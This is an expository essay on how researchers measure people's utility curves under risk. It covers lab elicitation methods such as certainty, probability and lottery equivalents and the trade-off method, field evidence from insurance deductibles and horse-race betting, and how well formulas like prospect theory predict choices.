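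Equal holdings may reflect a simple rule rather than a preference about risk. Putting the same number of tokens in each account is easy to do for 50 rounds, and so is spending the same amount on each, which produces the choices of a person with logarithmic utility. Three of Choi and colleagues' participants almost always kept ten tokens in each account and put the rest in the cheaper one. Dembo and colleagues suggest that people may simplify the task with such rules, or consider only some of the portfolios they could afford. An experimenter could distinguish the equal-number rule from risk avoidance by making each red token worth twice as much as a blue one. A person avoiding risk would then hold twice as many blue tokens as red, while a person following the rule would still hold equal numbers.

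## What happens when one person's curve is measured in several ways

The portfolio experiments tested whether any utility curve could fit a person's choices. An adviser recommending an operation or an investment needs the curve itself, drawn from the client's answers to a few questions. Under expected utility, every valid set of questions should give the same curve, but in practice the curves often differ.

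### Mosteller and Nogee's dice game

In 1949, the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee had ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen play poker dice for small change. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* recounts the experiment, which Mosteller and Nogee published in 1951. In each round, participants saw a hand of dice, a prize and the chances of winning. Those who accepted the bet won the prize if their roll beat the hand and lost 5 cents otherwise.

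The same person often accepted a bet on one day and refused it on another. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes a participant who was offered a bet with prizes ranging from 5 to 16 cents, and saw each version up to 14 times over several weeks. This person never accepted at 5 or 7 cents and always accepted at 16. In between, the acceptance rate climbed from 7% to 93% as the prize rose. Someone with a fixed utility curve who made no errors would have refused every prize below some threshold and accepted every prize above it.

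Mosteller and Nogee dealt with this by borrowing a rule from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who had repeatedly asked people which of two lights was brighter. They treated participants as indifferent at the prize they accepted half the time. With 14 answers per prize, an acceptance rate near 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so each indifference prize was only an estimate.

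The experimenters set the utility of no change at 0 and the utility of losing 5 cents at −1. If a person with a one-in-three chance of winning was indifferent between taking the bet and refusing it, then ⅓ · u(prize) − ⅔ = 0, and the prize had a utility of 2. They found seven such points for each participant and joined them with straight lines, which put a corner at every measured point. The students' curves tended to bend downwards and the Guardsmen's upwards. One student answered too erratically for the experimenters to draw a curve. They used the curves to predict which more complicated bets people would accept, and found the predictions "not so good as might be hoped", though generally in the right direction.

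Ward Edwards, another of Mosteller's doctoral students, soon identified a deeper problem. The calculation assumes that a person treats a one-in-three chance as exactly one in three. If people distort probabilities, each answer gives one equation with two unknowns, the utility of the prize and the distorted probability, which isn't enough to determine both.

### Three ways to ask

An analyst who uses certainty equivalents first assigns utilities of 0 and 1 to a worst and a best outcome, say $0 and $10,000. The client then states the sure sum that is as good as an even chance of $10,000 or nothing, and the analyst gives that sum a utility of 0.5. The sure sum the client considers as good as an even chance of the 0.5 sum or nothing gets a utility of 0.25, and the one as good as an even chance of the 0.5 sum or $10,000 gets 0.75.

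The analyst can instead fix several sure sums and ask for the probability equivalent of each, which is its utility.

The lottery-equivalent method makes both options risky. The analyst might offer a 50% chance of $5,000 and ask what chance of $10,000 the person would find equally good. If the answer is 30%, then 0.5 · u(5,000) = 0.3, so the utility of $5,000 is 0.6.

Suppose a client values every dollar equally and uses probabilities as stated, but gives losses twice the weight of gains. When an analyst asks for her certainty equivalents, the client treats all the sums as gains from $0. She answers $5,000, then $2,500 and $7,500, so her curve is a straight line.

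The analyst then offers a sure $5,000 and asks for its probability equivalent. With $5,000 on the table, she thinks of it as hers, so the gamble means gaining $5,000 with probability p or losing $5,000 otherwise. She is indifferent when

p · 5,000 = 2 · (1 − p) · 5,000,

which gives p = 2/3. The same reasoning applies to the other sums.

| Sure sum | Utility from certainty equivalents | Utility from probability equivalents |
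|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| $5,000 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| $7,500 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Her utility is straight except for a corner, which moves to whichever sure sum the analyst offers. Because the corner moves, her probability equivalents lie on a smooth, concave curve, and an analyst who used only this method would see declining marginal utility.

Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, tested for this kind of inconsistency by using each person's answer to one question to construct the other. If someone says that $4,000 is as good as an even chance of $10,000, and the experimenter later asks what chance of $10,000 is as good as $4,000, the answer should be 50%, even if the person distorts probabilities, because both questions concern the same sum and the same gamble. People's answers did not match, and probability equivalents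 gave systematically higher utilities, as they do for the client in the example. Hershey and Schoemaker suggested that people take a fixed outcome in the question as their reference point, as she does.

Even two measures of the same certainty equivalent can conflict. Loomes and Pogrebna compared the values people stated for a bet with values inferred from their repeated choices between the bet and various sure sums. For every bet, the stated values were higher.

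### Curves that shift with the probability

McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, objected that the usual methods produce a different curve for each probability used in the questions. Probability weighting would have this effect. A second client, for example, might have a straight-line utility curve but weight probabilities as Tversky and Kahneman's students did. He would value a 25% chance of $10,000 at about $2,900 and a 75% chance at about $5,700. An analyst who assumes expected utility would give these sums utilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The client would therefore look very averse to risk in questions with a 75% chance and slightly fond of it in questions with a 25% chance.

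In *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005) measured certainty equivalents for 34 French economics students, using a one-third chance of the better prize in some questions and a two-thirds chance in others. Assuming expected utility, the two-thirds questions gave a significantly more concave curve, but a standard adjustment for probability weighting removed the difference.

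McCord and de Neufville proposed lottery equivalents, which compare two risky options, because people seem to treat certainty as special. But this does not remove probability weighting. The second client would find a 50% chance of $5,000 as good as a 13% chance of $10,000, so the analyst would give $5,000 a utility of 0.26 instead of 0.5. Whether the method works better in practice depends on how strongly people overweight small chances.

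### Five questions about one illness

*Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) compared five methods in a single group of 65 economics students in Murcia, Spain. The students attended five paid sessions at least a week apart, with a different method in each. The students imagined living with one of two chronic illnesses for 13, 24 or 38 years. Health economists use such questions to place an illness on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health).

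The table shows the median answers for the milder illness and 24 years. In every gamble, the worse outcome was immediate death. The last column gives the utility that these medians imply for the illness under expected utility, if every year of life counts equally.

| Options compared | What the student stated | Median answer | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years ill for certain, or a chance of 24 healthy years | The chance | 68% | 0.68 |
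| Years ill for certain, or the chance just stated of 24 healthy years | The years ill | 27 | 0.60 |
| 24 years ill for certain, or the chance just stated of healthy years | The healthy years | 28 | 0.79 |
| 35% chance of 24 years ill, or a chance of 24 healthy years | The chance | 17% | 0.49 |
| 35% chance of 24 years ill, or a 35% chance of healthy years | The healthy years | 11 | 0.46 |

In the second and third rows, someone who followed expected utility would have answered 24 years. The three methods that included a certain option produced different utilities, all higher than those from the two methods with only risky options. The difference between those two methods was not statistically significant.

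That last agreement depends on the assumption that 24 years are worth exactly twice as much as 12. When Bleichrodt and colleagues fitted a power curve in which later years count for less, the two risky methods gave significantly different results for both illnesses and all three durations. With their median exponent of 0.45, the 0.46 in the bottom row becomes 0.70.

The first and fourth rows conflict regardless of how people value extra years, because both options last 24 years. Given the 68% answer, expected utility predicts that a 35% chance of the illness should be as good as a 24% chance of full health, but the median student said 17%. This is another example of the common-ratio effect.

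In the first kind of question, the chance that students demanded also rose with the number of years, from 58% for 13 years to 72% for 38 years, but in the fourth kind it stayed at 16% or 17%. If the illness had seemed easier to bear over longer periods, the answers to both kinds of question should have changed.

No theory the researchers tried reconciled all five methods, though prospect theory fitted to the students' own answers came closest. The choices were hypothetical, and every student did the sessions in the same order. But other work also points to certainty as a major source of trouble. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility performed well when no outcome was close to certain, but failed near certainty for about 40% of participants. The evidence for lottery equivalents is less clear, because Abdellaoui and colleagues also tried them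 with their French students and found that the answers were noisier than those from their main methods and partly disagreed with those answers.

### The trade-off method

In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996), Wakker and Deneffe proposed a method that makes probability weights cancel out. Abdellaoui and colleagues used a version with French francs. One lottery gave a one-third chance of 5,000 francs and otherwise 2,000, while the other gave a one-third chance of x₁ and otherwise 1,000. The experimenters looked for the x₁ that made the student indifferent between the two.

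Let w be the weight the student puts on the one-third chance, whatever it may be. Indifference means that

w · u(x₁) + (1 − w) · u(1,000) = w · u(5,000) + (1 − w) · u(2,000),

and rearranging gives

w · [u(x₁) − u(5,000)] = (1 − w) · [u(2,000) − u(1,000)].

In the next question, x₁ takes the place of 5,000, and the experimenters look for a new amount x₂:

w · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − w) · [u(2,000) − u(1,000)].

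The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal too. Dividing both by w leaves

u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(5,000).

The step from 5,000 to x₁ therefore adds as much utility as the step from x₁ to x₂. Further questions add more steps of equal utility, and the lengths of these steps show the shape of the curve. If the steps get longer, each additional franc adds less utility.

The weight cancels only if it is the same in every question, so the probability must stay fixed, the outcomes must all be gains or all be losses, and the amount in the chain must always be the better outcome or always the worse one. The analyst doesn't need to know what the probability is, though. In one of Wakker and Deneffe's experiments, participants chose between operations without knowing which of two diseases they had. In the other, the return on an investment depended on who won an election.

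In the operations experiment, Wakker and Deneffe started from six years of life and asked four trade-off questions. They then asked for certainty and probability equivalents. The table gives average answers from 41 people, 20 of whom answered the probability questions.

| Utility | Years from trade-offs | Years from certainty equivalents | Probability equivalent of the trade-off years |
|---|---|---|---|
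| 0.25 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 0.88 |

Under expected utility, the two columns of years would match and the last column would equal the first. The probability equivalents make people look far more averse to risk than their trade-offs do. With money, trade-offs and certainty equivalents did not differ significantly, but probability equivalents were again too high. The trade-off curves for money and years of life were similarly curved, so the participants' greater caution about years of life seems to come from something other than the shape of the curve.

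Trade-off curves have some independent support. Abdellaoui and colleagues also asked 47 students to judge directly which increases in money felt equally large, with no risk involved, and the resulting curve did not differ significantly from the trade-off curve. The students could have produced this match by adding similar amounts in both tasks. But the questions about certainty equivalents with a one-third chance, which are quite different, gave much the same curve for the 34 students who answered them.

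### Errors along the chain

For gains, the trade-off method generally gives a gently concave curve. *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv, 2007) reviews earlier studies and reports that the typical curve for losses is slightly convex, though many individuals have straight or concave ones. The paper's own experiment combined short trade-off chains with certainty equivalents. Of the 48 students tested, 26 had a curve that was concave for gains and convex for losses, and only one had a curve that was concave throughout.

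To allow for errors, they counted a student's curve as concave for gains if its slope fell at four or more of seven measured points. They would not have needed such a rule if individual curves had bent steadily in one direction. They also fitted power curves to smooth out the errors, and for the median student these explained 99% of the variation. This is weaker support for the formula than it appears, because a straight line also explains about 99% of the variation at evenly spaced points along a perfect power curve with the median exponent for gains, 0.72.

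Each trade-off answer becomes part of the next question, so an early error shifts all the later points. If utility is a straight line and the errors in different answers are unrelated, the typical error in the sixth amount is about 2.4 times the typical error in a single answer.

A consistent bias can also change the curve's shape. Suppose someone with straight-line utility has a correct step of 2,000 francs but always states an amount 5% too high. Starting from 5,000, this person answers 7,350 instead of 7,000, and the next question starts from 7,350. By the sixth answer, the steps have grown from 2,350 to about 3,000 francs, so the analyst sees a concave curve even though the person's utility is a straight line. Wakker and Deneffe suggest checking for inconsistencies by repeating the chain with different fixed amounts. That would catch many random slips, but someone who overstates every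 answer by 5% would produce lengthening steps again.

*A tractable method to measure utility and loss aversion under prospect theory* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon, 2008) avoids the chain by asking for separate certainty equivalents, all with the same probability. The method treats the weight of that probability as an unknown and estimates it together with the utility curve. An error in one answer therefore doesn't affect the other questions, and the procedure takes about 15 minutes. But the analyst has to choose a formula for utility in advance. The paper mainly uses a power curve, which is smooth everywhere except possibly at zero, whatever the client answers.

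### What an estimate assumes

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, offer a method that needs neither a formula for utility nor consistent answers. They cite evidence that people repeat the same risky choice only about 75% to 85% of the time. In their model, a person adds a random error to each lottery's expected utility (EU) and picks the lottery with the higher total. The chance of choosing lottery W over lottery Y is

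1 / (1 + e^(−[EU(W) − EU(Y)] / σ)),

where σ measures the size of the errors. If σ is 0.05 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, a lottery whose expected utility is 0.05 higher wins 73% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.15 wins 95% of the time. This gives the same kind of gradual rise that Mosteller and Nogee observed. A computer then searches for the utilities and the σ that make the person's actual choices most probable.

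The search covers only curves that are concave, never fall as money increases, and have a slope below a limit that the analyst sets beforehand. Chen and Liu take these conditions from economic theory and describe the slope limit as mild. In tests with a simulated decision-maker, adding such conditions improved the estimates. This improvement is expected when the simulated person's curve has the assumed shape, but a real client's curve may not have that shape.

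A convex utility curve explains every choice of a gambler who always prefers an even chance of $0 or $10,000 to a sure $5,000, and who chooses the same way at every other stake. But no concave curve gives the gamble a higher expected utility than the sure sum, so the best estimate of σ is infinite. The model therefore treats a consistent gambler as someone who chooses at random. Chen and Liu note that an infinite σ means no permitted curve can explain the choices overall, and that the analyst can then relax the conditions. If a client gambles only at some stakes, the estimate might be finite, and the model would attribute those gambles to error.

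The slope limit rules out a sudden jump, such as the one at $10,000 for the woman who needs an operation. It still allows corners, and the standard estimate has them. The probability of the observed choices depends only on the utilities of the payoffs that appeared in the lotteries, and Chen and Liu prove that joining these points with straight lines always gives one of the best-fitting curves. Any other permitted curve through the same points, smooth or not, fits the choices equally well.

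Suppose the client's answers show, without error, that $5,000 has a utility of 0.6 on a scale from 0 at $0 to 1 at $10,000. If more money is never worse, the utility of $7,500 could be anything from 0.6 to 1. Requiring the curve to be concave narrows this to between 0.8 and 0.9, although the client has not answered any question about $7,500.

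## What insurance and betting records show

Many people who insure their homes also buy lottery tickets. They pay more than the average loss to avoid one risk, and more than the average payout to take another. A concave utility curve can explain the insurance but not the ticket, because someone with such a curve turns down even a fair bet. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, quotes Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage on how the economist Alfred Marshall dealt with this conflict. Marshall kept the assumption that each extra pound adds less utility, and gave up the idea that people maximise utility when they take risks.

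### A curve that bends both ways

In 1948 Friedman and Savage did the opposite, keeping expected utility and giving up concavity. Appelbaum and Katz, in *Market Constraints as a Rationale for the Friedman-Savage Utility Function*, describe the result as a curve that is concave, then convex, then concave again as wealth rises. Such a curve can be perfectly smooth. With wealth w in thousands of dollars, one example is

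u(w) = w + 10 · cos(3.6° · (w − 50)).

This curve always rises between $25,000 and $175,000. It is concave below $75,000, convex between $75,000 and $125,000, and concave above $125,000. A person with $60,000 would pay about $550 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $30,000, although the average loss is only $300. The same person would pay about $1,400 for a 1% chance of winning $90,000, although the average winnings are only $900.

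Friedman and Savage asked only whether people choose as if they consulted a "wiggly utility curve" before buying a policy. At other levels of wealth, people hardly ever choose that way. With this curve, a person with $100,000 would rather flip a coin between $50,000 and $150,000 than have $115,000 for certain. A person with $150,000 would refuse to pay $9,000 for full insurance against a 10% chance of losing $100,000, even though the average loss is $10,000.

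In 1952 Harry Markowitz objected that people do not behave like this. According to a talk summary from the Oxford Mathematical Institute, utility in his theory depends on how far wealth departs from its customary level, and it has an upper and a lower limit. Scholten and Read, in *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis*, write that he expected people to seek risk when gains are small or losses are large, and to avoid it when gains are large or losses are small. Markowitz's curve can be as smooth as Friedman and Savage's, but its bends have to move when the person becomes richer or poorer instead of staying at fixed sums. The corner used to answer Rabin's theorem has to move in the same way.

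### The price of a lower deductible

Insurance records also show how much people pay to avoid modest risks. Home and car policies usually have a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays, and a lower deductible means a higher premium. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, found that most customers in his home-insurance data chose low deductibles even though the extra premium was much larger than the average saving. Relative risk aversion is the usual measure of risk aversion multiplied by wealth, and it equals 1 for a logarithmic utility curve. Fitting a standard curve to these customers' choices required a value in the hundreds.

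Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, studied 4,170 households that had bought both car and home policies from a large American insurer for the first time in 2005 or 2006. The company's files listed the deductibles each household could choose from and the price of each. The researchers estimated each household's chance of making a claim from more than a million yearly records for each kind of policy. The table gives averages across all the households, and the average saving is the chance of a claim multiplied by $250.

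| Cover | Chance of a claim in a year | Extra premium for a $250 deductible instead of $500 | Average saving | Households choosing $250 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, collision | 6.9% | $54 | $17 | 26% |
| Car, other damage | 2.1% | $30 | $5 | 53% |
| Home | 8.4% | $56 | $21 | 31% |

When Barseghyan and colleagues explained the choices by the curvature of utility alone, they estimated a coefficient of absolute risk aversion of 0.0129. For a household with $50,000, this means a relative risk aversion of 645. A person with an exponential utility curve and a coefficient of 0.0129 would refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $54 or win any amount, however large.

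### Curvature or distorted probabilities

A household might pay a lot for a lower deductible because its utility curve bends sharply, or because it treats a claim as more likely than it is. To allow for both, Barseghyan and colleagues gave a policy with premium p and deductible d the value

(1 − Ω) · u(w − p) + Ω · u(w − p − d),

where Ω is the probability that the household acts on, whatever the true chance of a claim.

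A menu of three deductibles can separate Ω from the utility curve, which a single choice between two cannot do. Suppose a household has a 5% chance of a claim and would pay at most $50 to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500. It might have a straight utility curve and act as if the chance were 10%, or it might use the correct 5% and have a risk aversion of 0.00222. These explanations imply different payments for a further cut from $500 to $250. With a straight curve, the household would pay up to another $25, because it values every dollar of cover equally. With a bent curve, it would pay only $18.61, because the last few hundred dollars of a loss matter most to it and it has already insured those.

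In the estimates, households acted as if a 2% chance of a claim were 8%, a 5% chance 11% and a 10% chance 16%. The researchers estimated these distortions without imposing a formula on them. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula for losses gives similar values (6%, 11% and 17%), but it rises more steeply between 2% and 5% than the households' choices imply.

The main evidence against curvature alone is that households' choices varied less with their own risk than it predicts. In the model with only curvature, a household with a 10% chance of a claim would pay $131 to cut the deductible from $1,000 to $500, about four times the $34 that a household with a 2% chance would pay. When the model also includes distorted probabilities, the amounts are $104 and $57. A model with only distorted probabilities also fitted the data significantly better than one with only curvature.

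Loss aversion does not explain the pattern either. If people count losses from their present wealth, both the premium and the deductible are losses, so the corner at zero has no effect on their choice. If they count losses from what they expected, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, a claim does hurt more. But disappointment strong enough to make a 2% chance of a claim count as 8% would make a 10% chance count as about 38%, far above the estimated 16%. Gul's theory of disappointment has the same problem, with a 10% chance counting as about 32%. Barseghyan and colleagues therefore reject both theories as the only explanation, though either effect could be present alongside probability weighting.

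They also suggest that probability distortions may resolve Rabin's paradox while leaving some curvature in the utility function. Allowing for these distortions lowered their main estimate of risk aversion by 95%, to 0.00064. But with an exponential utility curve, someone that risk-averse would still refuse an even chance of losing about $1,080 or winning any sum, however large. The estimated curvature depends heavily on the assumed formula. When they used a power curve and assumed an average wealth of $33,000, risk aversion fell to about 0.00001, making the utility curve almost straight over these stakes. The estimated probability distortions hardly changed, so the records are much more informative about Ω than about the utility curve.

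### Other explanations for the same choices

A household that acts as if a 5% chance of a claim were 11% may simply believe that it is 11%. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues point out in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* that, under expected utility, attitudes to risk can differ because of beliefs as well as curvature. A household with that belief and a gently curved utility function would satisfy every axiom of expected utility. The deductible study could not distinguish wrong beliefs from probability weighting. The difference matters for policy because telling people their true risk could change their choices if they are misinformed, but might do nothing if they know the odds and still give a claim extra weight.

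In *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus*, Starc, Ericson and colleagues (2016) offer a method for separating risk aversion from risk without claims data or assuming that customers' beliefs are accurate. But for a simple policy with one possible loss, customers will make the same choice from every menu whether they believe the chance of loss is 11% or believe it is 5% but weight it as 11%. A researcher would have to ask customers what they believe to distinguish the two cases.

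Habit could also produce these records. Barseghyan and colleagues used only each household's first choice, so that unthinking renewals would not distort the results. But a first choice can follow a rule of thumb too. The most popular deductible was $500 for all three kinds of cover, although a home claim was four times as likely as a claim for other car damage. If a customer always picks $500 regardless of the chance of a claim, an analyst may conclude that the customer gives a small chance almost as much weight as a larger one. The distortions remained when the researchers removed some deductibles from the menus in their analysis, but the customers had still chosen from the full menus.

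A shortage of cash is a more rational motive. In Federal Reserve surveys reported in 2025, 48% of American adults said they could not cover an unexpected $2,000 expense from liquid savings. A large deductible might force such a household into expensive debt, which could put a corner in its utility curve at the point where the cash runs out. But borrowing costs alone don't seem large enough to explain the premiums. On average, cutting the home deductible from $1,000 to $500 cost $74 a year and saved $42. If borrowing the extra $500 after a claim cost $150 in interest, the lower deductible would save another $13, leaving $19 unexplained.

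Sellers influence the choice as well. Collier and Ragin (2018) examined nearly 180,000 policies from the American federal flood programme, which private insurers sell. About 12% of new customers insured their homes for more than the cost of rebuilding them. They paid an average of $71 for the extra cover, which was worth $1.53, since damage exceeded the rebuilding cost in only 0.02% of cases. Even if Tversky and Kahneman's formula worked for such a tiny probability, it would raise the value of the extra cover to no more than about $21. The share of customers who overinsured ranged from zero to a third, depending on the insurer. Customers' tastes seem unlikely to differ that much between companies selling the same federal insurance. Insurers have reasons to recommend too much cover, such as higher commissions.

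Some households fit expected utility fairly well, even though the average household does not. When Barseghyan and colleagues allowed preferences to vary across households, their estimates implied that about a quarter treated a 5% chance as roughly 6% or less. Two earlier studies, of telephone-wire insurance and British horse races, had found little evidence of probability weighting, although both assumed a particular formula for it.

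### Long shots at the racetrack

Racetrack records provide a test of the other half of Friedman and Savage's puzzle. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, used data on all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Betting at random lost an average of 23 cents per dollar, betting on the favourite in every race lost 5.5 cents, and betting on horses at odds of 100/1 or longer lost about 61 cents. Economists call this pattern of larger losses on longshots the favourite–longshot bias, and Snowberg and Wolfers also found it in Australia and Britain.

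A convex utility curve can explain why bettors accept poor returns on long shots, but so can a tendency to overestimate small chances. Bets on a single winner can't distinguish these explanations, because for any odds and any frequency of winning, an analyst can find either a utility for the prize or a distorted probability that makes the bet just acceptable.

Friedman and Savage wrote that expected utility lets one infer people's reactions to complicated gambles from their reactions to simple ones. Snowberg and Wolfers applied this idea to exactas, bets that name the first two horses in order. If one horse is at 4/1, which pays four dollars for every dollar staked, and another is at 9/1, bettors who have straight-line utility and misjudge probabilities see the horses' chances of winning as 1/5 and 1/10. If the first horse wins, the second horse's chance of beating the rest is 1/10 divided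 by 4/5, or 1/8. Bettors therefore see the exacta's chance as 1/5 · 1/8 = 1/40, or odds of 39/1. The same calculation for the reverse order gives 1/45, or 44/1. The average odds in the data for these exactas were 39/1 and 44/1.

A bettor with correct beliefs and a convex curve considers only the overall chance and the prize, so an exacta at 39/1 should lose as much on average as a bet on a single horse at 39/1. The misperception model came closer than the convex curve to the actual price for 58% of 197,551 exactas and 71% of 137,756 trifectas, which name the first three horses in order. Neither model was accurate. Average errors for exactas were 28% under misperception and 34% under the convex curve, and both models missed clear patterns at long odds.

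The successful model assumes that bettors distort the chance of each step and then multiply the distorted chances. If they calculated the overall chance first and then distorted it, the predicted prices would be the same as with the convex curve. The result therefore counts as much against theories that weight overall probabilities, such as rank-dependent utility, as against Friedman and Savage's curve. Bettors might misjudge the odds, or they might enjoy long shots for reasons unrelated to money. Either explanation fits the result as long as they evaluate the bet one step at a time.

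Snowberg and Wolfers also tested a well-known claim about loss aversion. Earlier, smaller studies had reported that bettors back moderate long shots more heavily in the last race of the day, which Kahneman and Tversky took as a sign that people who are behind want to break even. In Snowberg and Wolfers's data, returns in the last race did not differ significantly from those in other races.

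## How well smooth formulas predict choices

The insurance and betting records are evidence against the simplest smooth curves. But a formula that is wrong in detail can predict choices better than one that fits the data more closely, because people's answers contain errors and a formula with few parameters is too inflexible to fit those errors.

### Why a wrong curve can predict well

Suppose a man's utility curve is straight except for a corner at $40, where the value of an extra dollar falls by half. An analyst who doesn't know this asks him for his certainty equivalents for four different probabilities of winning $100, and each answer is off by $6 to $9. The analyst then fits a power curve, whose only parameter is the exponent, and gets a best fit of about 0.70.

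| Chance of $100 | True certainty equivalent | The man's answer | Fitted power curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $14 | $20 | $10 |
| 40% | $28 | $21 | $27 |
| 60% | $44 | $53 | $48 |
| 80% | $72 | $66 | $73 |

Joining the answers with straight lines keeps the error in each answer, so the joined curve differs from the true values by $7 on average. The power curve differs from them by about $2.50, even though it has no corner, because answers that are too high partly offset answers that are too low. The joined curve also appears to have a step at $20, because utility rises as much between $20 and $21 as between $21 and $53, and it doesn't show the real corner at $40.

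If the man answers each question repeatedly, with unrelated errors of about $7, the errors in his average answers shrink. The power curve's typical error stays at about $3 however often he answers, because the curve has the wrong shape. By the fifth repetition, joining the averages becomes more accurate than using the power curve.

The power curve does well here because it has one parameter, not because it is smooth. A curve with a corner at $40 and one free parameter for the drop in slope would average out the errors just as well and have the right shape. But the analyst would have to know where to put the corner, so a smooth curve is a reasonable default when that is unknown.

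### The contests of the 1990s

In 1994 David Harless and Colin Camerer compared theories of risky choice on fit and parsimony, using 23 sets of experimental data. Their method counts the patterns of answers that a theory allows. Suppose an experiment has three pairs of lotteries, designed so that under expected utility a person who prefers the safer option in one pair prefers it in all three. Of the eight possible patterns of answers, expected utility allows only two, all safe or all risky. A theory that allows these two patterns and others always fits at least as well, so Harless and Camerer asked whether the improvement was large enough to justify the extra patterns.

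No theory was clearly the best. The shortlist, from most flexible to simplest, was mixed fanning, prospect theory, expected utility and expected value. Under mixed fanning, people grow more cautious as the lotteries improve, then less cautious among the best ones. An analyst who cares more about parsimony would choose a theory later in the list. Expected utility predicted choices well when both lotteries in a pair offered the same possible prizes, and poorly when one lottery gave zero probability to a prize that the other offered.

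John Hey and Chris Orme published a different kind of comparison in the same year. They had 80 people make 100 choices between lotteries on each of two occasions, then fitted expected utility (EU) and several more general theories to each person separately. For about two in five people, none of the general theories fitted significantly better than expected utility. For many of the others, the improvement was significant but modest, and Hey and Orme suggested that "EU plus noise" was a reasonable description of behaviour.

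The questions in the 1994 experiment favoured that conclusion. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, point out that it included no losses and deliberately left out the kinds of pairs on which expected utility had performed worst. Their own experiment included both. Each of 177 undergraduates and 94 business students made 100 choices, with prizes of up to $750 for the business students. Either expected utility or rank-dependent utility fitted almost everyone's choices best, and rank-dependent utility was the best fit for the majority.

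Prospect theory did worse than rank-dependent utility because most participants seemed to subtract a loss from the money the experimenters had given them and judge the amount left. People may not treat losing money they were given as a loss. Prospect theory did better when participants had first earned the money they could lose.

### How much of the predictable variation a formula captures

These contests ranked theories against one another, but the best of them might still have been poor. A forecaster also needs to know how much better any theory could do. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define a model's completeness as the share of the predictable variation that it captures:

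completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

An early version of the paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), applies this to 8,906 certainty equivalents that 179 students in Zurich gave for 50 two-outcome lotteries. The baseline predicts that everyone states the lottery's expected value. To estimate the lowest achievable error, the researchers predicted each answer with the average of other answers to the same lottery. No rule based only on the lottery can do much better, because it has to make the same prediction for everyone. The researchers split the data into ten parts and tested each model on each part after fitting it to the other nine.

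| Prediction | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility with a power curve | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Average answer to the same lottery | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory, with four parameters, did nearly as well as a table of 50 averages. Nearly all of its improvement over expected utility comes from its curve over probabilities, which expected utility lacks. Its utility curve contributed almost nothing, since the fitted exponents of 1.02 for gains and 0.98 for losses make it close to straight on each side of zero.

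The completeness percentages depend on the baseline. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, reanalysed the 25 lotteries over gains using the midpoint between the two prizes as the baseline, which is a much worse forecast than expected value. Expected utility is 62% complete when measured from the midpoint, but the same errors make it 24% complete when measured from expected value. Prospect theory is 97% and 95% complete, respectively, so it leads with either baseline.

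### Would the formula have fitted anything?

A high score could also mean that the formula is flexible enough to fit almost any answers. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang tested this with invented data in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (final version January 2026). They drew random certainty equivalents for the 25 lotteries over gains, requiring only that each lie between the lottery's two prizes and that better lotteries get higher values. They then fitted the formula to each set. A formula's restrictiveness is its average error on such data divided by the average error of the expected-value rule. A restrictiveness of 0 means the formula can fit any such data, and 1 means it fits the data no better than the expected-value rule.

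Prospect theory with three parameters scored only 0.28 for restrictiveness, which means it removes 72% of the baseline error on invented data, compared with 95% on the real answers. Much of its success comes from its flexibility, though it does fit the real answers better than the invented data. Gul's two-parameter model of disappointment scored 0.47 for restrictiveness and only 27% for completeness. By this measure it fits the real answers worse than the invented data, where it removes 53% of the error.

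Prospect theory is less flexible when lotteries have more outcomes. Its restrictiveness rose to 0.57 for a set of three-outcome lotteries and to 0.83 for a set of six-outcome lotteries. A good fit to lotteries with many outcomes would therefore be stronger evidence for the theory than the 95% figure is.

Some parameters also contribute more than others. One parameter of the weighting function controls how strongly it curves, and another raises or lowers the whole function. A formula with only the curvature parameter was both more complete and more restrictive than one that combined the other parameter with a curved utility function. A researcher who wants a simple formula should therefore drop the curvature of the utility function before that of the weighting function.

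Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) extended the comparison to machine-learning methods in *Could It Have Fit Anything?* They tested a two-parameter version of prospect theory, which kept the utility curve's bend and the weighting function's curvature but dropped the parameter that raises or lowers the weighting function. This version predicted the Zurich students' answers nearly as well as the three-parameter version, and its restrictiveness was 0.58, compared with 0.12. It also predicted nearly as well as neural networks designed for tables of data, which had a restrictiveness of about 0.015 and could fit almost anything.

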